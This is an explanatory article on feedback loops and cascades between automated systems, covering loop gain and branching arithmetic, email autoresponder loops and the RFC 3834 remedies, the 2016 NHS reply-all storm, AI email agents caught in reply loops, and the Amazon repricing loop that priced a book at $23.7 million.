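# Feedback loops and cascades between automated systems

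## How one automated action sets off others

Automated systems often take one another's output as their input. A stock-control program reads a supplier's forecast, and a trading program reads prices that other trading programs have just moved. An autoresponder, a program that answers incoming messages automatically, may answer another autoresponder's message. Most of these exchanges end after a step or two, but a few go on until the result is far larger than anyone intended. Two pricing programs once raised the price of a book to $23.7 million, and automated selling contributed to the stock market crash of 6 May 2010.

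These older systems now operate alongside AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to take actions through tools such as email, a browser or a command line. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which an agent plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. Because each outcome informs the next plan, an agent can both start a chain of reactions and keep one going.

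The trigger of such a chain is the single action or event that starts it, though it need not be the whole cause of what follows. In a feedback loop, the chain returns to its start, so a system's output becomes its own later input. In a cascade, the chain spreads from system to system, whether or not it returns. Engineers deliberately build feedback loops into thermostats and cruise control, where a measured error produces a correction. But FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a summary of a textbook chapter on control engineering, lists instability among the drawbacks of feedback. Whether a loop settles or runs away depends partly on arithmetic.

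### The arithmetic of a loop

In an invented example, a café buys bread rolls from a bakery. Each Monday the café's program reads the bakery's forecast of what the café will need, adds 20% for safety, and orders that many rolls. The bakery's program subtracts 10% from each order for rolls that usually come back unsold, and publishes the result as its next forecast. On the first Monday there is no forecast, so an employee types in an order for 100 rolls. The bakery's program then forecasts 90, and the following Monday the café's program orders 108.

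If two systems multiply a quantity by *a* and *b* in turn, one full round multiplies it by *ab*. That product is the gain of the loop. After *n* rounds the quantity is (*ab*)^*n* times its starting value. It grows if the gain is above 1, persists if the gain is exactly 1, and dies away if the gain is below 1. The café multiplies by 1.2 and the bakery by 0.9, which makes a gain of 1.08. Small changes to either setting give very different histories for the same first order of 100 rolls:

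| Café's factor *a* | Bakery's factor *b* | Gain *ab* | Order after 10 rounds | After 30 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.08 | 216 | 1,006 | about 220,000 |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 66 | 29 | 2 |

The orders in the first row grow even though the bakery's program reduces every number it handles. Neither firm can tell from its own setting which row it is in. At a gain of 1.08, the order doubles about every nine rounds. Someone has about two months to notice a doubling if there is one round a week, but only about nine seconds if there is one round a second.

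A real order would never reach 220,000 rolls, because the bakery would run out of flour or the café out of money. A better way to end the growth is a stopping rule, a condition that ends a chain of reactions before it reaches such a limit. The café could require a person's approval after every ten automatic orders, which would halt the growth at 216 rolls. It could also use a circuit breaker, a stopping rule that halts activity automatically when a measured quantity passes a threshold. A breaker set at 300 rolls would trip in the fifteenth round.

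The same multiplication applies to a chain that runs in one direction, such as one in which errors pass from one language model to the next. In *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues had models answer a question in sequence and scored each answer for unsupported claims. In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 at the first model to 0.272 at the last, a factor of 0.644 overall, or roughly 0.8 per handoff. Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later models seem to have lost some true content along with the unsupported claims.

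This appears to conflict with a warning in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) that an agent typically accepts another agent's flawed output uncritically and that the error compounds at each step. In the paper's invented example, a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units as 105,000, and the agents after it buy materials, rearrange the factory and book trucks to match. Whether an error grows or shrinks depends on what the next system can check and what it does with the error. Each model in the experiment saw the original question and all earlier answers and only had to produce a better answer, whereas the purchasing agent in the example receives a number and spends money on it.

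### The arithmetic of a cascade

Gain describes the size of one quantity. For a cascade the useful measure is a count. Suppose the café's order leads the bakery's program to order flour and book a driver, and the flour order leads the mill's program to schedule a truck. The branching number, *m*, is the average number of further reactions that each reaction sets off. One trigger then produces *m* reactions on average in the first generation, *m*² in the second, and so on. The expected total *S*, counting the trigger, is 1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ and so on without end. Everything after the first term is *m* times the whole sum, so *S* = 1 + *mS*, and for *m* below 1 this gives

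*S* = 1/(1 − *m*).

A branching number of 0.5 gives an expected total of 2 events, 0.9 gives 10, and 0.99 gives 100. An increase from 0.9 to 0.99 would be hard to notice in day-to-day operation, yet it makes the average cascade ten times as large.

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, used this model to estimate how far price changes set off further price changes. They show that when the branching number is below 1, it also equals the share of all events that earlier events triggered. For a heavily traded futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of US shares, they put that share at about 30% in 1998 and above 70% from 2007. By the formula, each price change caused by outside news led to an average of about 1.4 price changes, counting itself, in the first period and more than 3.3 in the second. The estimate relies on the timing of the changes,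 so it could mistake a burst of separate reactions to one piece of news for a chain.

Totals also vary widely around the average. If follow-ups occur independently and at random (a Poisson distribution), then at *m* = 0.9 about 41% of triggers set off nothing. The mean total is still 10, but the standard deviation is 30, so an operator who has seen dozens of triggers die out still knows little about what the next one will do.

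At a branching number of 1 or more, cascades have no finite average size. At exactly 1, a cascade eventually dies out if the number of follow-ups varies by chance, but rare, enormous cascades make the average infinite. If every reaction instead sets off exactly one more, the chain never dies out, as when two programs each send one answer to every message they receive. Above 1, some cascades die out early by chance, and the others keep growing until an outside limit stops them, such as exhausted capacity, a stopping rule or a person who can switch the system off.

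### Delay, shared inputs and parts that work correctly

Both formulas leave out timing, and a late signal can turn a sensible correction into a harmful one. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulated a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. A second program forwards the requests and resends any that the server has not acknowledged after four steps. Under normal load, this is a harmless precaution against lost messages. But if a temporary surge leaves more than about 140 requests waiting, the server needs more than four steps to clear them, and the second program begins to resend requests that were never lost. The server spends part of its capacity on these duplicates, so the queue lengthens and more requests wait longer than four steps. The system recovered from a small surge, but after a larger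 one the backlog kept growing without bound, even though new requests had fallen back to 30 per step.

The failure can also be fixed without adding capacity. Farahbakhsh and colleagues report that it disappears if the waiting time lengthens after each attempt, and that it can disappear if the server handles original requests before repeats.

Nothing in that simulation was broken, since the server answered what it received and the other program resent what had gone unanswered. Farahbakhsh and colleagues trace such failures to cycles among components that are each stabilising on their own, where one component's attempt to recover disturbs the next. The safety engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson had already noted in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011) that accidents can come from parts that have not failed but interact in unsafe ways. They also discuss the sociologist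 Charles Perrow's idea of tight coupling, in which a change in one part rapidly affects many others, so that trouble escalates before operators understand it. Testing each part against its specification will not find this kind of fault, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) concludes that checks on components cannot replace checks on the whole system.

Systems can also act in unison without exchanging messages. Suppose forty cafés run the same stock program, read the same weather report and order from the same bakery. A forecast of sunshine raises all forty orders on the same morning. No café's order triggers another's, but the bakery receives the whole surge at once. AI agents may also share an underlying language model. Reid and colleagues point out that agents built on the same model can all fail on the same input, which makes their agreement weak evidence that they are right. In one of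 their invented examples, an inventory agent and a pricing agent receive the same forecast of a 300% surge in demand. The inventory agent buys stock on the assumption that prices will stay the same, while the pricing agent raises them by 250%, so the stock arrives just as the higher prices drive customers away.

### Starting a chain and causing its size

The usual way to test what caused such an event is to ask what would have happened otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the basic form as "If event *c* had not occurred, event *e* would not have occurred". The employee's first order passes this test, because if nobody had typed in 100 rolls, there would have been no forecast and no later orders.

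That shows only that the order started the chain. To find out why the result was so large, one has to keep the same first order and change the conditions. If the bakery had deducted a fifth instead of a tenth, the same 100 rolls would have dwindled to 29 after 30 rounds. If the café's safety margin had been 25% instead of 20%, with the bakery still deducting a tenth, the result would have been about 3,400 rolls instead of 1,006. Halving the first order under the original conditions would have halved the result to 503. The employee's order started the chain, but the margin and the deduction explain most of the growth to a thousand rolls.

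The simple test can also mislead. In cases that philosophers call pre-emption, a second cause would have produced the same effect without the first. If a colleague was about to type in the same order, the thousand rolls would have come anyway, but the first employee still caused the delivery. An action may also change when something happens without being what we would call its cause. In an example that the encyclopedia takes from Jonathan Bennett, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February, but by common sense the rain did not cause the fire.

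In computing, removing the trigger often does not end the failure. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) studied 22 outages at 11 organisations in which a self-sustaining effect kept the system down after the original disturbance had gone. Of the incidents drawn from public reports, about 45% had more than one trigger, and retries sustained more than half. Bronson and colleagues, who first described this class of failure, regard the sustaining loop as the root cause because many different triggers can lead to the same failed state (quoted in a blog post by Brooker, 2021).

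The physician Richard Cook would object to the phrase "root cause". *How Complex Systems Fail* argues that accidents in complex systems have several contributors, each insufficient alone, and that singling out one as the root cause reflects a social need for blame. That is hard to fault as a description of how accidents happen, and the café's margin, the bakery's deduction and the typed order support it. But Bronson and colleagues are choosing what to repair, and removing the loop, unlike removing the other contributors, also protects against triggers that nobody has thought of yet.

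### What the logs leave out

All these tests depend on someone being able to establish what happened. Suppose the café's growing orders lead the bakery to buy flour, the mill to schedule an extra truck, and a haulage firm's program to cancel a florist's delivery. The café's log shows the forecasts it received and the orders it sent, while the haulage firm's log shows a booking from a mill and a cancelled job. Each firm has a limited field of view, the part of the chain of events that its own logs can show. The florist has the most reason to ask what happened but has only a cancellation notice. Even if every log is accurate and complete, none of them shows the whole chain from the typed order to the missing flowers.

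Standard definitions allow this gap. NIST, the US standards institute, defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities, and each of the four firms has one. An *audit trail* must also be detailed enough to reconstruct who did what, and in what order. SNIA's storage industry dictionary likewise includes reconstruction in its definition. To build an audit trail for the whole chain, an investigator would need all four firms to have kept their logs, to hand them over, and to have clocks that roughly agree.

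Even the merged record would show only when each action happened, not which action led to another. The café's log places a forecast of 97 rolls after an order for 108, but it does not show that the bakery's program calculated the forecast from the order. A lineage record would show this, because it is data carried with a message or request that identifies the earlier action it came from. *Audit trail*, an entry in ATIS's telecommunications glossary, includes a similar sense of the term, data forming a logical path that links a sequence of events. If every order and forecast carried the number of the order that led to it, an investigator could trace the florist's complaint back to the café in a few steps. The café's program could also detect that a forecast derived from its own earlier order, and stop.

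A number that links an automated action to the actions it triggers works only if every participant passes it on. If one program drops the number, the link is broken for everyone downstream. A single company can require its own systems to pass it on, and firms that share a platform can agree to do so. Reid and colleagues distinguish these two settings from the open internet, where agents meet through public infrastructure and no central authority can impose such a rule.

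## Automatic email replies that answer each other

Email has no central authority, so anyone can run a mail server or attach an autoresponder to a mailbox. Programs that answer each other's mail have troubled administrators since at least the 1990s. Engineers have written detailed rules to prevent this, but following them is voluntary.

### Two out-of-office programs

Suppose Ana emails Ben and then switches on her out-of-office reply. Ben is already on holiday, so his program answers with a notice that he is away. Ana's program treats the notice like any other incoming message and sends Ben a notice that she is away. Ben's program answers that one too, and the two programs keep replying to each other.

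The branching number here is exactly 1. If every reply takes five seconds, the two programs send 720 messages an hour. By 9:00 on Monday they have sent about 46,000.

The messages can get longer even if they are sent at a steady rate. If each reply quotes the whole message it answers, the hundredth reply contains a hundred notices. The total space the messages take up then grows with the square of their number, and one of the mailboxes will probably fill up before Monday.

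### The same loop on a mailing list

A mailing list forwards every message it receives to all its members. Suppose a list has 1,000 members, and five of them have autoresponders that reply to the list and answer every list message but their own. One ordinary message draws 5 replies. The other four autoresponders answer each of those, which makes 20 replies in the second round and 80 in the third. The three rounds produce 105 replies, and the list delivers each one to all 1,000 members, for a total of 105,000 deliveries.

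| Autoresponders on the list | Replies in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 1,536 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 80 | 1,310,720 |

After the first round, each automatic reply triggers a reply from every other autoresponder on the list, so the branching number is one less than the number of autoresponders. If only one member's autoresponder answers list messages, it causes a minor nuisance because the replies stop after the first round. Two autoresponders answer each other endlessly, and with three the number of replies doubles every round. The size of the list doesn't affect this growth, but a larger list means more deliveries because each reply goes to every member.

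### The rules in RFC 3834

Moore (2004) set out the main remedies in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*. Engineers usually call it RFC 3834, after its number in the series that contains the internet's technical standards. Such documents use "must" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for an option.

The best-known remedy is to label automatic replies so that a program like Ana's can tell Ben's notice from a letter. Every email starts with a header, a block of lines such as From and Subject, most of which mail programs hide. Moore recommends that automatic replies carry a header line named Auto-Submitted with the value "auto-replied". An autoresponder should then not reply to any message in which this line has a value other than "no". If Ana's program both labels its own notices and checks for labels on others, the loop ends as long as Ben's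 program does at least one of the two; otherwise it continues.

In IANA's *Auto-Submitted Header Field Keywords* (2008), the official list of permitted values for the header that marks automatic email, a missing header means the same as "no", which indicates that a human wrote the message. If a programmer doesn't know about this rule and leaves the header out, the program's messages are therefore treated as written by a person.

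Another remedy is to leave the return address empty on automatic replies. Mail servers send reports of failed delivery to this address, which is separate from the From line that the reader sees. Suppose Ben's mailbox is full by Saturday. A server reports the failure to Ana, and her program answers the report. If that answer also fails, another report comes back, and Ana's program is now in a loop with a mail server. An empty return address on her automatic replies prevents this, because the server has nowhere to send a report. It also works as a second label, since Moore forbids autoresponders to answer a message whose return address is empty.

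However, Moore made the empty return address optional. A reply may instead use the address of a mailbox that never answers automatically. Woodhouse (2004), in *Stopping out-of-office auto-reply mail loops*, objected that the draft should have required the empty address. Woodhouse had expected users of faulty mail software to get the requirement weakened to a recommendation, and was amazed that the draft made it only an option.

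Moore also specifies that automatic replies should go to the return address of the message they answer. The five autoresponders in the mailing-list example reply to the whole list. This can happen when a program takes its destination from the Reply-To line, where a sender can ask for answers to go to the list. Moore argues that senders who fill in that line expect answers from people, who, unlike a program, understand who else will read them. Mailing-list software usually sets the return address to an administrative mailbox, so the five replies would go there and never reach the other autoresponders. Moore adds that an absence notice should go out only if the message names the absent person as a recipient. A message addressed to the list does not, so under this rule the five programs would have sent nothing.

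The remaining remedy works even when a program fails to recognise an automatic message. Moore recommends sending the same absence notice to the same person at most once every several days, with a default of seven. Ana's program would answer Ben's first notice and ignore the second, so the exchange would end after three automatic messages even if Ben's program followed no rules. On the mailing list, each of the five programs would answer the original author once and each of the other four once, for a total of 25 replies. Without the limit, the total would pass a million in the tenth round.

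### Forwarding loops and the Received lines

Some mail loops involve no replies. A user may forward work mail to a home address, forget, and later forward home mail to work. A single message then circulates between the two servers. RFC 3834's limits on automatic replies do not apply, because the servers are only forwarding the message.

Each mail server that handles a message adds a Received line to its header, so a server can detect a loop by counting these lines and reject the message when there are too many. RFC 5321, the 2008 standard for mail transfer, describes this method as effective and recommends a threshold of at least 100 so that messages with long but legitimate routes are not rejected. Some cloud services use a similar step counter.

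The Received lines are a simple lineage record, but only for one message. A reply is a new message with a new header, so its count starts again. Ana's and Ben's programs could exchange 46,000 notices without any notice carrying more than a handful of Received lines. Templeton proposes in *Autresponse Standards* that autoresponders copy the original message's Received lines into their replies. Templeton wants this mainly for tracing spammers, but the copied lines would also let a server check a reply's earlier history.

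The same weakness exists outside email. In 2024, researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security, found internet servers that answer each other's error messages endlessly. *Loopy Hell(ow)*, by Pan, Ascheman and Rossow, describes two servers that each treat the other's message as malformed and reply with an error message. One message with a forged sender address is enough to start the loop. According to CISPA's *Loop DoS*, about 300,000 internet hosts were vulnerable, and even the attacker cannot stop a loop once it starts. Earlier loop attacks sent traffic in circles between routers and ended after a finite number of rounds, whereas each round of these loops produces new messages, as with automatic email replies.

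### Why the remedies leak

The weekly limit suits absence notices, but a help desk cannot easily adopt it, because a customer may report two faults on the same day and expect a confirmation of each. Grubb, in *Autoreply Wars*, describes a loop at a help desk that used the ticketing program RT. Someone wrote to the help desk from an account whose autoresponder announced a change of email address. RT confirmed the message, and the autoresponder sent another announcement as a new message, not as a reply. RT confirmed that one too, and the loop never ended.

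Moore recommends that automatic replies use two further header lines, In-Reply-To and References, to identify the message they answer. A help desk could in principle use these lines to recognize a reply to its own confirmation and not answer it. An announcement sent as a new message has no such link, so it looks like a request from a customer.

Vivek Khera, another administrator in the same discussion, had dealt with many such loops. Khera argued that the only way to block them was to keep a list of addresses that had recently received an automatic reply, and suggested a window of about 30 minutes for RT. This works if the other program responds within the window. If it collects its mail only once an hour, each announcement arrives after the window has closed and the loop continues at 24 rounds a day, which is still far less harmful than a round every few seconds.

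Some automatic messages lack a usable label. The programmer Martin Tournoij wrote a detector of automatic mail and ran it on about 100,000 emails from a personal and a company archive, but does not give an overall success rate. The detector looked for the Auto-Submitted header, Microsoft's own header for suppressing automatic replies, the headers that mailing lists add, and one that Gmail uses to identify newsletters. For messages with none of these, Tournoij relied on less direct clues, such as a sender address that begins with "noreply", the lack of a plain-text version, or traces of the software that created the message.

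Such evidence is good but imperfect. One trace of a Java mail library appeared on thousands of newsletters and order confirmations, but also on about five ordinary messages in 50,000. Tournoij also found that many reports of failed delivery carry little to identify them. Because a single unrecognised program is enough to cause an infinite loop, the detector is backed up by a limit of one automatic reply per address every five minutes.

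Labels can also be lost in transit. Atlassian's *Jira Service Management not rejecting or filtering automatic reply emails* describes a case in which out-of-office replies kept opening new tickets at a help desk. Staff could see the Auto-Submitted line when they opened the message in Outlook, but it was missing from the copy that Microsoft's Exchange mail server passed to the help-desk program, so the filter didn't catch the replies. Atlassian had no fix of its own and referred customers to whoever ran their mail server. The email-software company Nylas also warns that some connections may not preserve the labels, and that a few servers, mostly older ones, send out-of-office replies without any.

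Developers also disagree about whether a program should always obey a label. In *Auto-Reply : Implement proper behavior to avoid loops (precedence header)*, jmdesp asked Mozilla to build loop prevention into its mail software. Another contributor objected that spammers could then add the label to their own mail to avoid automatic replies, and wanted users to write their own filters. jmdesp replied that most users know nothing about such filters. The request stayed open for about 18 years before Mozilla closed it as a duplicate.

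Banning automatic replies would prevent these problems, but it would also remove much that people rely on. Templeton points out that mailing lists use automatic replies to confirm that a new subscriber asked to join, and that a server that accepts a message and then cannot deliver it has to report the failure by email.

### The NHS mail storm of November 2016

In the largest mail storm with good figures, most of the traffic came from people's replies. On the morning of 14 November 2016, an IT contractor in Croydon sent a test message to a distribution list on NHSmail, the email system of England's health service, expecting it to reach fewer than 20 people. Because of a software configuration error, the list contained every NHSmail account in England, about 840,000. Recipients then used "reply all", and each reply also went to all of those accounts.

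Digital Health News' *500m emails flood NHS during #replyallgate* (2017) cites a report by NHS Digital, the body in charge of NHSmail. The system normally carried three to five million emails a day. On the morning of the incident, it carried 500 million in 75 minutes, more than a normal day's traffic every minute. The service did not crash, but the queues that had built up by 09:45 delayed mail for most of the day.

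Dividing 500 million by 840,000 gives about 600 messages to the whole list. That agrees with a same-day report by Silicon UK that hundreds of users had replied to the list asking to be removed. The storm did not require many careless people, because the branching number reaches 1 if one in 840,000 recipients replies to everyone.

NHS Digital's published figures do not separate automatic replies from human ones, but a rough calculation suggests that automatic replies played a small part. If one account in twenty had an out-of-office reply switched on, and each answered every list message to its sender alone, these replies would have added 5% to the total number of emails, or less if they followed the weekly limit. An automatic reply would have generated as many emails as a human one only if it had gone to the whole list. Most of the automated traffic came from copying each message to 840,000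 accounts, but people decided to send those messages. RFC 3834 would have made little difference, because its label for automatic messages does not belong on an email from a person.

Administrators ended the storm by disabling "reply all" across the service and deleting the list. The system should already have limited how many emails a user could send at once. NHS Digital's contract with Accenture, the supplier, required this limit, but Accenture had not yet delivered it.

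Users could not see the problem coming, because the list looked to each of them like a small group, and they could not measure it afterwards. Silicon UK quotes an estimate of 186 million emails, which a Twitter user got by multiplying about 151 messages per person by 1.2 million users. Digital Health News' *Whoops, I sent an email to 840,000 NHS accounts* (2016) put the figure at 250 million, based on staff who had received up to 300 replies. Both estimates extrapolated from individual inboxes while much of the mail was still in queues. Only the operator's records covered the whole system, and they showed a total at least twice as high as either estimate.

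### AI email assistants

AI agents that answer email have repeated the oldest of these mistakes by responding to out-of-office replies. Algor and Belyea (2026) report in *Auto-reply detection* that customer-service agents built by their company, Ada, sometimes fell into loops this way. Some conversations ran to thousands of turns, were hard to detect and end, and significantly raised the cost of running the language model. Ada was already checking email headers for out-of-office replies, but some got past the check.

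Ada's engineers chose to have the agent's own language model judge whether a message is automatic, rather than have a separate filter examine every incoming message before the agent saw it. They did so because the model can read the whole conversation and recognize that it is making no progress. The drawback, which Algor and Belyea acknowledge, is that the check is not guaranteed to run on every message. The model now catches about 8,000 automatic messages a week, but Algor and Belyea do not report how many it misses. One of its categories is for other AI agents. A cap on the number of replies to one address would still be a useful backup, since two agents told to answer each other can continue as long as two out-of-office programs.

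The AI assistants of 2025 and 2026 follow no common practice for labelling their own messages. Cloudflare's *Email agent*, a guide for developers, describes a toolkit that adds header lines named X-Agent-Name and X-Agent-ID to outgoing mail. The toolkit also has a function that checks incoming mail for Auto-Submitted and two similar headers, but it would not recognise a message as automated if the message carried only the toolkit's own X-Agent labels. The developer also has to call this function, and the guide's first example answers every message without it.

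Other companies use their own labels. According to Microsoft's *Email exfiltration controls for connectors*, its automation tool Power Automate can insert a line naming the tool, so that administrators can block unwanted forwarding. MultiMail's *Machine-Readable AI Disclosure for Every Email Your Agent Sends* advertises a signed line that identifies a message as AI-generated and names its operator. A recipient's software can use each label only if it recognizes the format.

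Workspace Studio, Google's tool for building automated "flows", gained a step in September 2026 that sends email replies without a person involved (Google, 2026). The announcement does not mention any label on these replies. Google's *Guide to Starters & Steps in Workspace Studio*, which predates the new step, explains that flows ignore email from other flows by default, to prevent loops, and that users can switch this protection off. The protection would not stop a loop between a flow and an autoresponder that is not a flow.

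Google also lets administrators require a person's approval before a reply shares data outside the organisation. Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* describes a similar approval step before Cowork sends a message. If the person approving reads the messages, this slows any loop to the speed at which they click a button. Approval also makes it unclear whether an email written by an AI agent should be labelled Auto-Submitted, because Moore reserves that label for messages that no human submitted.

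An AI assistant's developer has a practical reason to leave the standard Auto-Submitted label off the assistant's emails. WHMCS's *Auto-Submitted Header Errors* explains that its help-desk software never imports email replies that carry this label. This prevents loops, but it would also discard a sensible answer that an assistant had written for a customer. The label was meant for mail that needs no answer, so it is a poor fit for an assistant that often writes to get a reply.

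A new label could separate these two meanings. *Agent Attribution Header Fields* (Chuang and Gustafsson, 2026), written by two engineers at Google, proposes a header line named Agent-of that marks a message as the work of an AI agent and gives the email address of the person responsible for it. If one agent creates another, the new agent should receive the same information. Recipients must check a digital signature before they use the line, although the signature cannot prove that the information is true. The proposal would give the victim of a loop someone to write to, but it has no rule about when a program should leave such a message unanswered. The draft is experimental and expires on 21 December 2026.

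## Two pricing programs and a $23.7 million book

When two pricing programs respond to each other's prices, the prices can grow in every round, unlike the notices that two autoresponders exchange, which stay much the same. In April 2011, two such programs raised the price of a biology book on Amazon to $23,698,655.93.

Many of the independent shops that sell through Amazon use a repricer, a program that changes their prices in response to competitors' prices. The Markup cites a 2016 Northeastern University study of more than 16,000 items on the site, in which shops with repricers changed their prices tens or even hundreds of times a day.

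### How Eisen worked out the rules

Michael Eisen, an evolutionary biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the story in a blog post, *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). A researcher in his laboratory wanted an extra copy of *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's out-of-print 1992 book on developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones. A shop named profnath was asking $1,730,045.91 for one of the new copies. The other, from bordeebook, cost $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

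Eisen suspected a joke at first, but both shops were well established, with thousands of customer ratings in the past year. The next day both prices were close to $2.8 million and less than $5,000 apart. By the end of that day bordeebook's price had risen to $3,536,675.57. This was 1.270589 times profnath's price, the same ratio as on the first day.

Eisen kept reloading the page until he saw the other half of the pattern. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. This continued without deviation for the next week.

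The published prices fit these rules closely. Applying both multipliers twice to bordeebook's $2,198,177.95 gives a price about 40 cents below the $3,536,675.57 that Eisen saw. Sutter's CNN report *Amazon seller lists book at $23,698,655.93* (2011) says that Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April. Ten rounds in those ten days would bring the price to within $50 of the actual peak.

### Fifty-one days to $23.7 million

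The gain of this loop is 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684. The price therefore rose by almost 27% a day and doubled about every three days.

When the climb ended, bordeebook's price fell to $134.97, which can serve as an ordinary starting price. The number of rounds *n* from there to the peak follows from 134.97 × 1.2684^*n* = 23,698,655.93. Taking logarithms gives

*n* = ln(23,698,655.93 / 134.97) / ln(1.2684) ≈ 12.08 / 0.238 ≈ 50.8.

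At one round a day, the price thus passes $23.7 million on the 51st day.

The same formula gives a rough start date. If the programs had followed the same rules from the beginning, a price of $134.97 would have taken about 41 days to reach the 8 April level. A starting price of $50 would have taken 45 days, and one of $200 would have taken 39. All three put the start in late February, so the price had probably been climbing for about six weeks before anyone in Eisen's laboratory looked for the book.

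Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* pointed out that the loop was fairly slow because the programs seemed to check prices only once a day. At 100 rounds a day, a rate within the range the Northeastern researchers found for price changes, the whole climb would have taken about 12 hours.

### What would have stopped it

Eisen concluded that neither program had a built-in check on whether its prices were sensible. Victor Rosenman, head of the repricing company Feedvisor, told CNN that sellers can easily prevent such a climb by setting minimum and maximum prices, and called failing to do so "a very basic mistake".

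The table shows bordeebook's price under three sets of rules, starting each time from $134.97 on day 0.

| Rules | Gain | Day 10 | Day 30 | Day 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As Eisen observed them | 1.268 | $1,455 | about $169,000 | about $24.9 million |
| The same, but bordeebook's program never goes above $500 | 1.268 until the ceiling | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| profnath undercuts by 25% instead of 0.17% | 0.953 | $83 | $32 | $12 |

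A ceiling in either program would have kept the prices from climbing indefinitely. With the $500 limit, bordeebook's price stops rising on the sixth day and profnath's settles at $499.15. The book would still have been far too expensive, and perhaps nobody would have noticed. Hern (2012), in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, suggested an upper bound at which the program notifies a person, which would also bring the price to someone's attention.

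Changing the multipliers is a less practical remedy. To bring the gain below 1, profnath would have had to undercut bordeebook by more than 21%, or bordeebook would have had to keep its markup below 0.17%. Neither shop could have known these limits from its own settings. A gain below 1 would also make the prices sink towards zero unless a program had a minimum price.

Falling prices are the more common result. The bookseller Gregory (2011) wrote in *The Genetics of Book Price Design* that most used-book prices race to the bottom because so many programs undercut one another. Many books end up at a penny, and the sellers make their money on shipping. If both programs had used profnath's multiplier, the gain would have been 0.9966 and the price would have halved about every 204 rounds.

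### Why a shop would charge more than its rival

Eisen could see only the prices, so the explanations of the two rules are inferences. The explanation for profnath's rule is simpler. The seller presumably owned a copy and wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin.

It is harder to see why bordeebook would price the book 27% above the only other new copy. Eisen considered that some buyers might pay extra for a shop with far more positive ratings, but thought this risky to rely on. Eisen's preferred explanation was that bordeebook did not have the book. If a customer ordered it, the shop would buy profnath's copy and send it on, so its price had to cover the purchase and leave a profit.

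Gregory offers another possible motive, which would apply even if bordeebook had the book in stock. Some sellers price above their competitors to suggest that they have a better copy, and Gregory says this can work. The observed prices fit both explanations equally well. Evidence from bordeebook's stock records could settle the matter, but none of the published accounts includes any.

### How the climb ended

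On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. Eisen wrote only that somebody had noticed. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) says that profnath noticed and cut the price. The news agency UPI reported that Eisen thought an Amazon worker had probably spotted both prices and corrected them by hand.

The new prices make part of UPI's version unlikely. Bordeebook's $134.97 was 1.270589 times profnath's $106.23, so bordeebook's program almost certainly set its own price, and a person needed to change only profnath's. That person could have worked for either profnath or Amazon. Press attention did not prompt the change, which came before Eisen's post on 22 April and the CNN report three days later.

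The reset did not fix the cause. bordeebook's program was clearly still applying its old markup, and if profnath's had also kept its rule, the price would have passed the old record around 9 June. Anderson found on 23 April that the price had already risen to $237.19. The old multipliers would have given $217.15 after two rounds and $275.44 after three, so someone may have adjusted a setting. When TeleRead covered the story, profnath was the only shop listing a new copy, so its program had no rival program to form a loop with.

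Nobody has published the programs' logs or an account from either shop, so what started the loop is unknown. It may have begun when one shop listed a copy while the other's was already on sale. With a gain of 1.27, almost any starting price would have led to the same result, give or take a few days, so knowing the trigger would explain little about the final price.

Eisen could infer the rules from outside because both prices were public, only two shops were involved and their multipliers never changed. He expected the pattern to be harder to work out with more sellers. An extreme price alone is weak evidence of a loop, since Fortune (2020) lists competing algorithms as only one of four likely reasons for strange prices in online shops. Amazon probably had the most complete record of the prices, but that record would not have shown the rules inside the shops' programs.

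None of the accounts reports a sale at the extreme prices. The shops may have lost a customer who would have paid $50 for a new copy, but anyone who just wanted to read the book could buy a used one for $35.54.

### The one-penny fault of December 2014

Sellers did lose money on the evening of 12 December 2014, when the prices of many products on Amazon's British site fell to one penny. The sellers all used RepricerExpress, repricing software from a company in Derry, Northern Ireland. Feedvisor, a competitor, estimated that the fault affected around 2,000 sellers and up to 75 million items, according to Business Insider's *Up To 75 Million Items Were Slashed To 1p*.

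The fault began at about 19:00. The company had stopped sending wrong prices by about 20:00 but needed several more hours to restore the old ones. The Guardian's *Amazon sellers hit by nightmare before Christmas* describes a toy seller, Martin Le Corre, who learned of the problem when a competitor phoned. By the end of the hour Le Corre had 1,600 orders, some for as many as 100 copies of one product.

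The 2014 fault may not have been a feedback loop. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) attributed it to a "self-reinforcing loop" but gave no source. Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) reported three days after the event that the cause was still unclear. In a statement that ChannelX (2014) printed in full, the chief executive said only that a problem caused "incorrect pricing to be sent to Amazon".

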